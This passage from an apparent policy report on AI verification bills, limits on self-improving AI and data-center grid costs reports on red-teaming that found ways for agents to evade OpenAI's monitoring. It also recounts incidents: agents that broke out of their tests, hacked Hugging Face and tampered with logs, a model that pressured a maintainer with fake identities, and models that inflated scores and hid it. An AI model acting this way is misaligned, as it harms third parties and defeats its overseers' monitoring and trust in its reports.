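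The Accord is much faster than any of the bills, but the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. It is also only a promise, so a company that dropped its auditor would embarrass itself and annoy the White House but not break a law. For Hickenlooper, the Accord weakens the case for another voluntary scheme, because the leading American developers have already agreed to outside audits. A law could still add penalties, public reports and a duty that outlasts this administration.

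### What outside evaluators have found

The most useful recent evidence comes from *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It describes a test of the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor AI agents working inside the company. OpenAI gave two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, deep access for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

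OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as it reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

This is good evidence that outsiders can quickly find important weaknesses if a company gives them access. It also supports the broad access in the FRONTIER Act, because they could not have discovered the unmonitored training runs by questioning a finished model through an app. But OpenAI had agreed to the test. A company with more to hide might refuse, and the VET AI Act would allow it to.

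After studying internal data from Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers accelerate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

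### Cost, secrecy and captured evaluators

The largest companies' weakest objection to verification is its cost. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If verification cost $50 million a year, three years of it would cost $150 million, or at most 1.5% of that spending. Delays and senior engineers' time could cost more than the verifier's fee.

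A shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger problem than the price. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The VET AI Act would have the Commerce Department study whether evaluators have enough staff, tools and computing power. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly report on the market for verifiers. Under that bill, developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so the requirement would never take effect if none qualified.

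Companies also have good reason to worry about secrecy. An evaluator with broad access could leak trade secrets, and anyone who broke into the evaluator's computers might learn how to get around a model's safeguards. Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and taking no copies. The FRONTIER Act also exempts verifiers' reports from public records requests and lets companies redact the published versions.

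METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that redaction can go too far. The FRONTIER Act would give the government the full report on request and let officials, including state attorneys general who opt in, challenge excessive redactions. This would help enforcement more than public understanding, because companies could still redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which outside experts would most want to examine.

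The hardest problem is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. The FRONTIER Act, like the VET AI Act, lets the company choose its evaluator, which creates the incentive that Hickenlooper warned about in 2024. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular serious flaw. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one overlooks it is

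1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A company that could consult all five verifiers before hiring one would often find a verifier willing to approve its model. Even if it couldn't, a verifier hoping to keep a rich client would have reason to be lenient. Boeing employees faced a similar conflict of interest when they checked their own company's work for the FAA.

The FRONTIER Act has provisions to discourage verifiers from being lenient. A verifier must lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves that their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may attract more firms to a risky business, but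 it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

Congress could further reduce the conflict of interest by having the government assign verifiers and collect the fees from developers. A verifier would then have less to gain by pleasing the company. The government would need enough expertise to make good assignments. Congress would also have to limit the government's discretion, because it could favor friendly firms or punish companies it disliked.

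## Limiting AI that improves itself

In Detroit, Hickenlooper did not distinguish between the worry that AI will build better AI and the worry that it will go where its operators have not allowed it to go, though either can happen without the other. "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," he said. Gioino also quotes him describing machines "reinventing themselves sometimes outside the fence line" of their proper domain, which he said should cause real concern.

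Three days later, Hickenlooper took a firmer position. In his letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, published on his office's website, he wrote that the Senate should "consider banning" recursive self-improvement to keep AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". In Detroit, he had used the word "unlimited", which left room for a limit short of a ban. Asking the Senate to consider a ban does not commit him to supporting one, and he did not define what he might ban.

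What a ban would stop depends on how it defines self-improvement. The Decoder describes full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help, which Anthropic said in June had not happened yet. A ban on that alone would have stopped nothing companies were doing at the time. Partial versions are already routine, however. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging to running experiments, and it carried out the second stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague request. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would outlaw this work too.

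### AI agents that left their test environments

The remark about a fence line fits several incidents from 2026. In one, which OpenAI disclosed in July, the company had given about 1,200 internal AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated with each other and got internet access without permission. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

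The same month, Anthropic investigated three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to accounts of two other cases. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. In the other case, Claude got around a paywall to fetch Georgia vote counts for one of Anthropic's internal projects, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voters' records.

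These agents misused abilities they already had, and the incidents did not make them more capable. A ban on self-improvement would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies can reduce the danger by isolating tests better, giving agents fewer permissions and watching them more closely, but these measures would not stop an AI from designing a much better successor without leaving the company's computers.

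The two problems can make each other worse. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults. An AI with harmful goals could also sabotage the training of its successor. Hickenlooper therefore had good reason to mention both, but a bill would need separate provisions for them.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

Self-improvement accelerates if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. A simple model makes this precise:

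1. AI does all the research, and its research speed is proportional to its capability.
2. Each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles the software's capability r times. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples capability. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple to double capability.
3. To double capability once, total effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before.
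4. After each doubling, the AI works twice as fast.

Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
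| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

Full automation is therefore not enough for runaway growth. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r stayed at 2 forever, capability would become infinite after about 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how much better AI could become before then.

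They cite estimates of r by the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the plausible range extends below 1 for two of the areas, and the widest range runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, a rough measure. Companies were also adding computing power quickly in those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, and including those could raise r.

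Chan and colleagues use the averages from these estimates to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take five weeks. Their calculation assumes that doubling the automated workforce makes research about 2.6 times faster. That seems generous, because they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same r of about 1.4, the simpler formula implies that each doubling would take 82% as long as the last and that the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

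The automated workforce could number in the millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. Models in one set of research tests used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

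### Computing power and other brakes

Most importantly, the model leaves out computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training AI models. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the chips that thousands of people use now, so they couldn't test most of their ideas right away.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments can show what will work in a large model, the shortage of chips matters much less. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but it is unclear how far they can extrapolate.

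Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for the effect of limited chips. It treats labor and computing power as equally important to the discovery of better methods:

research speed = √(labor × computing power).

With the same chips, four times as much labor only doubles the speed, and nine times as much triples it.

Work that only people can do also limits how fast AI can improve itself. If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would be at most ten times faster. Large training runs take time too, sometimes three months or more, although a company can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

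The supply of training data may also run short. An AI can quickly check whether a change to a program made it faster, but testing an idea in biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research long before it does at everything else. Ability at AI research drives the feedback loop, so a regulator who waited for AI to surpass people in every field would act too late to control the loop.

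### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

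The main public measure of progress is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialized for tests than its competitors'. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

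METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence and dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR was there by invitation, so it could not insist.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still describe the recent gains as a single jump, but that the internal models rule this out. The size of the speedup also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

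Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks individual researchers must have sped up far more than Anthropic as a whole. Capability depends on training chips as well as software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. By Cotra's formula, that requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

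Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, but one year of data from one company cannot show that it will keep compounding. METR found that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

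Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for this. It is met when progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

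### Epoch AI's test of AI working alone

METR studied people working with AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI had to do a whole research project by itself. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

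GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and the model had inflated its score. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for both. If the existing technique scored 50 points and the human one 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would score 51.5. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups were also misleading. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts include acknowledgments that this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A company that relied on such work would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

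Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, but still did not match the original score. Carrying out a known idea was therefore also difficult, although one task is weak evidence about the rest of AI research. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

These results are consistent with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up people's research before it can do the research alone. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would not affect most of the current acceleration, because people still take part in the work.

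### Bans

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban AI based on what it can do. In their summary, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that companies can easily modify to do so. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

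A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and had clear rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but those start at 25 years.

The summary does not mention AI-assisted coding. Programmers could presumably keep using a permitted model for ordinary software, but not for advanced AI development during the pause. It is less clear which models would be permitted. "Match or exceed" sets the threshold near human ability, and the best models already match experts at many tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would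 ban.

According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. This would restrict a way of doing research rather than a level of ability. A ban on any AI that helps build better AI would cover the coding tools that Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff use every day. If the ban covered only AI that works without people, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without reading it. A bill would have to specify how much of the work people must do and who would inspect the company's records to confirm that they did it.

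Congress could require that humans choose the research goals, approve each large training run and understand the main changes to a model. Ordinary coding help from AI would remain legal. Inspectors could interview the people responsible and read the records of their decisions, which would make approvals without real review riskier for the company. But as AI did more of the work, fewer employees would be able to judge it.

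In his reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen instead called for a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). This is close to the purpose in Hickenlooper's letter, and it would allow ordinary coding help unless that help led to such a risk. Van Hollen also wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and the same evaluators could check for evasion.

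The word "could" makes the ban hard to apply, because evaluators can test whether an agent obeys a shutdown command but can't be sure that a more capable successor will. If companies had to prove that evasion was impossible, the ban would cover nearly all advanced research. It might apply only after an incident like the one at Hugging Face if the government instead had to prove that evasion was likely.

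### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggests slowing the feedback loop by having a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Staff could still use an older model for coding and experiments. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

A fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles once a year, a 90-day wait means the research is done by a model only slightly less capable than the newest. If it doubles every six weeks, the model doing the research has less than a quarter of the newest model's capability. The wait therefore slows progress little in normal times but restrains an intelligence explosion. That would suit Hickenlooper, who objects to "unlimited" self-improvement but likes the companies' speed.

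The rule would need a measure of "much stronger". Without one, a company could make a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies could check which model the staff and automated systems were using.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller research continues. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one large training run evidently postpones them much less than slowing all the research around it would.

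Chan and colleagues suggest other controls on systems that automate AI research. Companies might have to test or run these systems on networks with no outside connection, which would also address the fence-line problem. Data center operators could prepare to pause particular AI research jobs in an emergency. To do that, they would need to distinguish a job that trains a better AI from an ordinary customer's work.

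### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Programmers could use as much AI help as they liked, as long as the resulting model stayed within the limit.

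As a yardstick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also one of Chan's coauthors, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model gives two words probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The test takes little compute and gives an exact answer, which is attractive in a rule. Outside evaluators could run it with access to the model's probabilities and a text the developer had not used in training.

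Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, reinforcement learning can teach a model to work on a program for hours without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

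Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. A developer might make its model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test while keeping the skills that matter for research. He expects a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, since they could improve their models that way without reaching the limit. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but weaker ones to using it alongside tests of hacking, biology and AI research, which would detect gains from reinforcement learning.

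A government could also limit how fast AI improves instead of how capable it becomes. Chan and colleagues list this among the options policymakers should consider, and it would directly address an intelligence explosion. But METR's figures show that such a limit would be hard to enforce. If the law allowed twice the old pace, Anthropic would comply under the estimate of 1.4 and break the law under the estimate of 2.9, even though both come from the same assessment. Companies would argue over the method, and a government could choose the one that favored a particular company. Congress would need to choose a measure before setting the limit, just as the FAA agrees on the tests for a new airplane before anyone flies it.

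## Making data centers pay for grid upgrades

Hickenlooper expects the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), whose main purpose is to speed up permits for energy projects, to make data centers pay for the new lines and substations they need. Gioino quotes him saying the cost will be "completely borne by the data center". President Trump signed the bill into law on 3 December, 17 days after the interview, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Regulators still have to turn the law's rules on data centers into electricity rates, so it is too early to know how much data centers will pay.

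### How the cost of a power line reaches household bills

An electricity bill covers the power itself, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry it over long distances, and the local wires that deliver it. A utility pays to build a line, then recovers the money from its customers over several decades, with a return for its investors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees most transmission rates. State commissions oversee local wires and decide how to divide a utility's costs among households, shops and factories.

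Suppose a data center needs a power line and substation that cost $300 million. If the utility spreads the cost equally over a million customers, each pays $300. If it charges the data center instead, the other customers pay nothing.

The utility would spread each customer's $300 share over 40 years. With a 7% return and equal annual payments, it would collect about $22.5 million a year, or $22.50 per customer. Each customer would pay $900 in total.

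The example also leaves out what the data center pays toward the rest of the grid. Suppose the existing transmission network costs $950 million a year and serves 9,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, so customers pay $100,000 per MW. A data center then adds 500 MW. The results depend on the price of the upgrade and on who pays for it:

| Upgrade | Who pays for it | Data center's yearly payment | Other customers' yearly cost per MW |
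|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Everyone | $48.6 million | $97,250 |
| $300 million | Data center | $70 million | $95,000 |
| $1 billion | Everyone | $51.3 million | $102,500 |
| $1 billion | Data center | $122.5 million | $95,000 |

In every row, the data center also pays its share of the existing network. With the cheaper upgrade, other customers gain even if everyone shares the cost, because the data center helps pay for lines that already exist. They lose money if the upgrade costs more than about $670 million. A rule like the one Hickenlooper described protects them from that loss and increases their gain when the upgrade is cheap.

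Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that utilities are putting billions of dollars of upgrades for data centers into rates that everyone pays. The utilities justify this with a 1994 FERC pricing policy, which generally lets a utility charge a customer either for a share of the whole network or for the upgrade that customer needs, but not both. Peskoe thinks the policy reflects an outdated model of the industry and wants FERC to revisit it.

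### What the law requires of data centers

BAAJA would be a major shift in transmission pricing, according to Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*. Utilities would have to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce other customers' charges. States could go further by adopting policies from the bill's "Ratepayer Protection Floor". King, Bower and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* that the bill explicitly prohibits charging other customers for data centers' costs.

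Both analyses cover the text senators introduced on 30 September, before the Senate revised it. According to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026), that text also directed FERC to write a rule protecting customers from the "incremental" costs of very large users, meaning costs that would not exist without those users.

Hickenlooper's word "completely" is too strong for the mechanism he proposes. FERC has to decide which costs count as incremental, and companies can challenge its rule in court. States regulate many of the local lines and substations that a data center needs, and they can choose whether to adopt the Ratepayer Protection Floor. Households in states that decline it would depend more on their state's existing rules.

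FERC has many other tasks under the law. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question for the commission is how to prioritize the new work. Utilities will keep building for data centers in the meantime, so households could end up paying for some of those projects if FERC takes a long time to issue the rule.

### Faster permits for power lines, wind, solar and gas

The rest of the law is much broader, speeding up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, wind and solar farms, mines and oil drilling, according to *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026).

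Federal agencies must study a large project's environmental effects before approving it. King and colleagues report that the most detailed kind of study takes a median of 34 months for a transmission line and 15 for a pipeline. A high-voltage line between states takes ten years on average and may never be built. The September text set up a federal framework for permitting these lines and sharing their costs, and required grid planners to plan lines between regions.

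Cost sharing matters because a line can cross one state to serve customers in another, and the first state may refuse to pay for it. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, considers cost sharing probably the most important part of the bill (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*). The cost-sharing provisions apply to lines that benefit many customers, so they may sometimes conflict with the idea that a data center should pay for everything built because of it.

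Hickenlooper said that Trump dislikes wind and solar, but that the bill would treat them the same as natural gas. Equal treatment could help renewable energy more, because so much of it is waiting to connect. King and colleagues found that over 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were seeking a grid connection at the end of 2025. Renewables and storage made up 85% of that total, although developers would never build some of these projects.

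Their model of the September text predicts 17 to 249 gigawatts of additional clean power by 2040. It also predicts that liquefied natural gas exports would be 8% to 15% higher than without the bill. On balance, greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 would be 5 to 148 million tonnes lower. The top of that range is about 30 times the bottom, so the model is better evidence that emissions would fall than of how much they would fall.

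Hickenlooper considered this compromise "much improved" from where it started but wished it went further. Gioino does not quote him on what he would add.

### From the first Senate vote to the President's signature

Four senators negotiated the bill: the Republicans Shelley Moore Capito, who is also Hickenlooper's partner on the VET AI Act, and Mike Lee, and the Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich. It then moved through Congress in less than a month:

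| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Senate opens debate | 73–25 |
| 18 November | Senate adopts a revised text | 69–27 |
| 19 November | Senate passes the bill | 62–33 |
| 1 December | House opens debate | 213–210 |
| 1 December | House passes the bill | 46 Democrats in favor |
| 3 December | Trump signs it | |

Trump had endorsed the bill by the time of Hickenlooper's interview, and Republican leaders wanted to pass it before Democrats took over Congress in January. Only one House Democrat had supported opening the debate (Inquisitr, *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill*, 2026), but 46 voted to pass the bill (Chastain, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*, 2026).

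According to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026), 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and the independent Angus King backed the bill in the final vote. Thirty Democrats voted no, so the support Hickenlooper had expressed in the interview put him at odds with most Senate Democrats.

### Objections to the bill

Some opponents objected to parts of the bill other than the charges on data centers. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted no because she thought changes to historic preservation rules weakened tribes' sovereignty and their right to be consulted. Huntington (2026) reports in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* that tribes made a similar complaint. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, feared that transmission developers would take farmers' land, and complained that the Senate had not voted on his amendments to protect it.

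Environmental groups were divided. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates found common ground in the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. A major concern was access to the courts. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned that the bill would cut the time to sue over a project from five years to 150 days. A shorter period gives developers certainty sooner, but residents may need months to organize and find a lawyer.

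St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even groups that opposed the bill consider its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals.

*BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher, 2026), a memo to congressional staff, argues that the bill would speed up data center construction against voters' wishes and do little or nothing to make electricity more affordable. The climate group Evergreen Action takes the opposite view in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). They could both be partly right, since faster permits can make power cheaper for everyone and also make it easier to supply more data centers.

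### When an upgrade serves several users

Charging a data center for a new power line is simple if the line runs to its site and serves nobody else. It is harder when the data center's demand overloads lines far away and the utility replaces them with larger ones that also help other customers.

Suppose a $300 million line serves a data center and a growing town, and the data center uses 60% of the line's capacity. If they split the cost by use, the data center pays $180 million. But if the town alone would have needed only an $80 million line, and the data center pays for the cost it added, it pays $220 million. Both methods are reasonable, but the second shifts $40 million from the town to the data center.

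Timing is another difficulty. If the first data center pays for a whole line and a second one connects five years later, the second benefits from a line it didn't pay for. A utility can solve this by charging the second company and refunding part of the first company's payment.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, proposes a version of this in which data centers would pay 100% of the cost of network upgrades upfront, with appropriate credits, and also pay for their continuing use of the grid. Its complaint to FERC concerns PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and divides the cost of some lines among its members. As a result, Marylanders can end up paying for lines that serve data centers in Virginia.

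FERC issued an order in June on how large users connect to PJM's grid. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### When a data center closes early or uses less power

A data center's owner may cancel it, close it or use far less power than planned, but the utility still has to recover the cost of the line. Suppose the data center is paying for the $300 million line in equal installments over 40 years and closes after ten. It has paid $225 million, but about $279 million of the original cost is still unpaid, because most of the early payments went to the investors' return, as with a mortgage. Unless the contract covers this, the remaining customers will probably have to pay.

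A data center that pays according to use and draws half the planned power causes a similar problem. It would cover only $11.25 million of the line's $22.5 million yearly cost.

Utilities can protect other customers in several ways:

- The data center pays for the line before construction starts.
- It posts a deposit or a bank guarantee.
- It pays for a minimum share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
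- It pays an exit fee if it leaves early.

Making data centers pay for grid upgrades in advance protects other customers the most but favors the richest companies. A deposit is cheaper for a new company, but it protects other customers only if it covers the unpaid cost.

In March 2026, leading AI and cloud computing companies pledged to the Trump administration that they would fund new power supply and grid upgrades for their data centers "whether or not they use the electricity", in the words of Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026). But Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* points out that the pledge is voluntary and has no legal force.

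The Energy Department also wants better tracking. It told FERC in an October filing that continuously checking whether a project had opened, shrunk or been cancelled could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Developers sometimes request power in several places before choosing one site, so a utility that plans for every request may build too much.

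### State tariffs and federal rules for large users

A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and conditions. Many states have been adopting special tariffs for very large customers, which can include the minimum payments and exit fees that a general federal rule may leave out. In 2025, for example, Ohio regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. If such a data center used only half the power it reserved, other customers would have to cover 15% of the related costs instead of 50%.

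Oregon regulators ordered Portland General Electric in May 2026 to put data centers above 20 MW in a separate rate class, as Energy Storage Wire's *FERC Complaint Asks Federal Regulators to Reallocate PJM Transmission Costs* reports. A separate class makes it easier to identify the costs that data centers cause and keep them out of household rates. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power* lists Hickenlooper's state, Colorado, with Utah and Virginia among the states where regulators have been developing rules that make large users cover their own costs.

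State tariffs are limited because they differ and a state cannot control what its neighbors do. Maryland could write an excellent tariff and still pay part of the cost of lines for data centers in other states. A state that wants investment may also offer data centers easier terms than its neighbors do.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, a separate bill that the House passed in September, takes a milder approach. Its text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), sets a standard under which rates for large customers recover the "full, incremental cost of upgrades", which is close to Hickenlooper's "completely borne". But NACo's *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* explains that states would only have to consider adopting the standard. The bill cleared its committee 52 to 0, and such agreement is easier to reach when a bill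 leaves the final decision to the states.

FERC can act more directly on transmission. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules for large users were adequate or to propose changes, according to White & Case, a law firm. The orders cover users with a peak demand above 50 megawatts that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts, and address both network upgrades and the price of transmission. But FERC unanimously declined to take over the process of connecting large users, which states have traditionally controlled, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*.

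Heinrich had proposed giving FERC that power in an earlier bill, the GRID Savings Act. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* sets a threshold of 150 MW "behind a single point of interconnection". A company might avoid that threshold by building two 140 MW data centers with separate connections. Any size limit gives companies a reason to split projects this way, but a low one such as Oregon's is harder to stay under.

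### Higher prices for electricity itself

Data centers can also raise the price of electricity, even if they pay for every line and substation they need. In a regional power market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price that all buyers pay. Suppose 10,000 MW of supply is available at $100 per MW, and power from the next plant costs $150. If data centers raise demand from 10,000 to 10,500 MW, the price rises to $150 for everyone. Existing customers then pay $500,000 more for the same amount of power.

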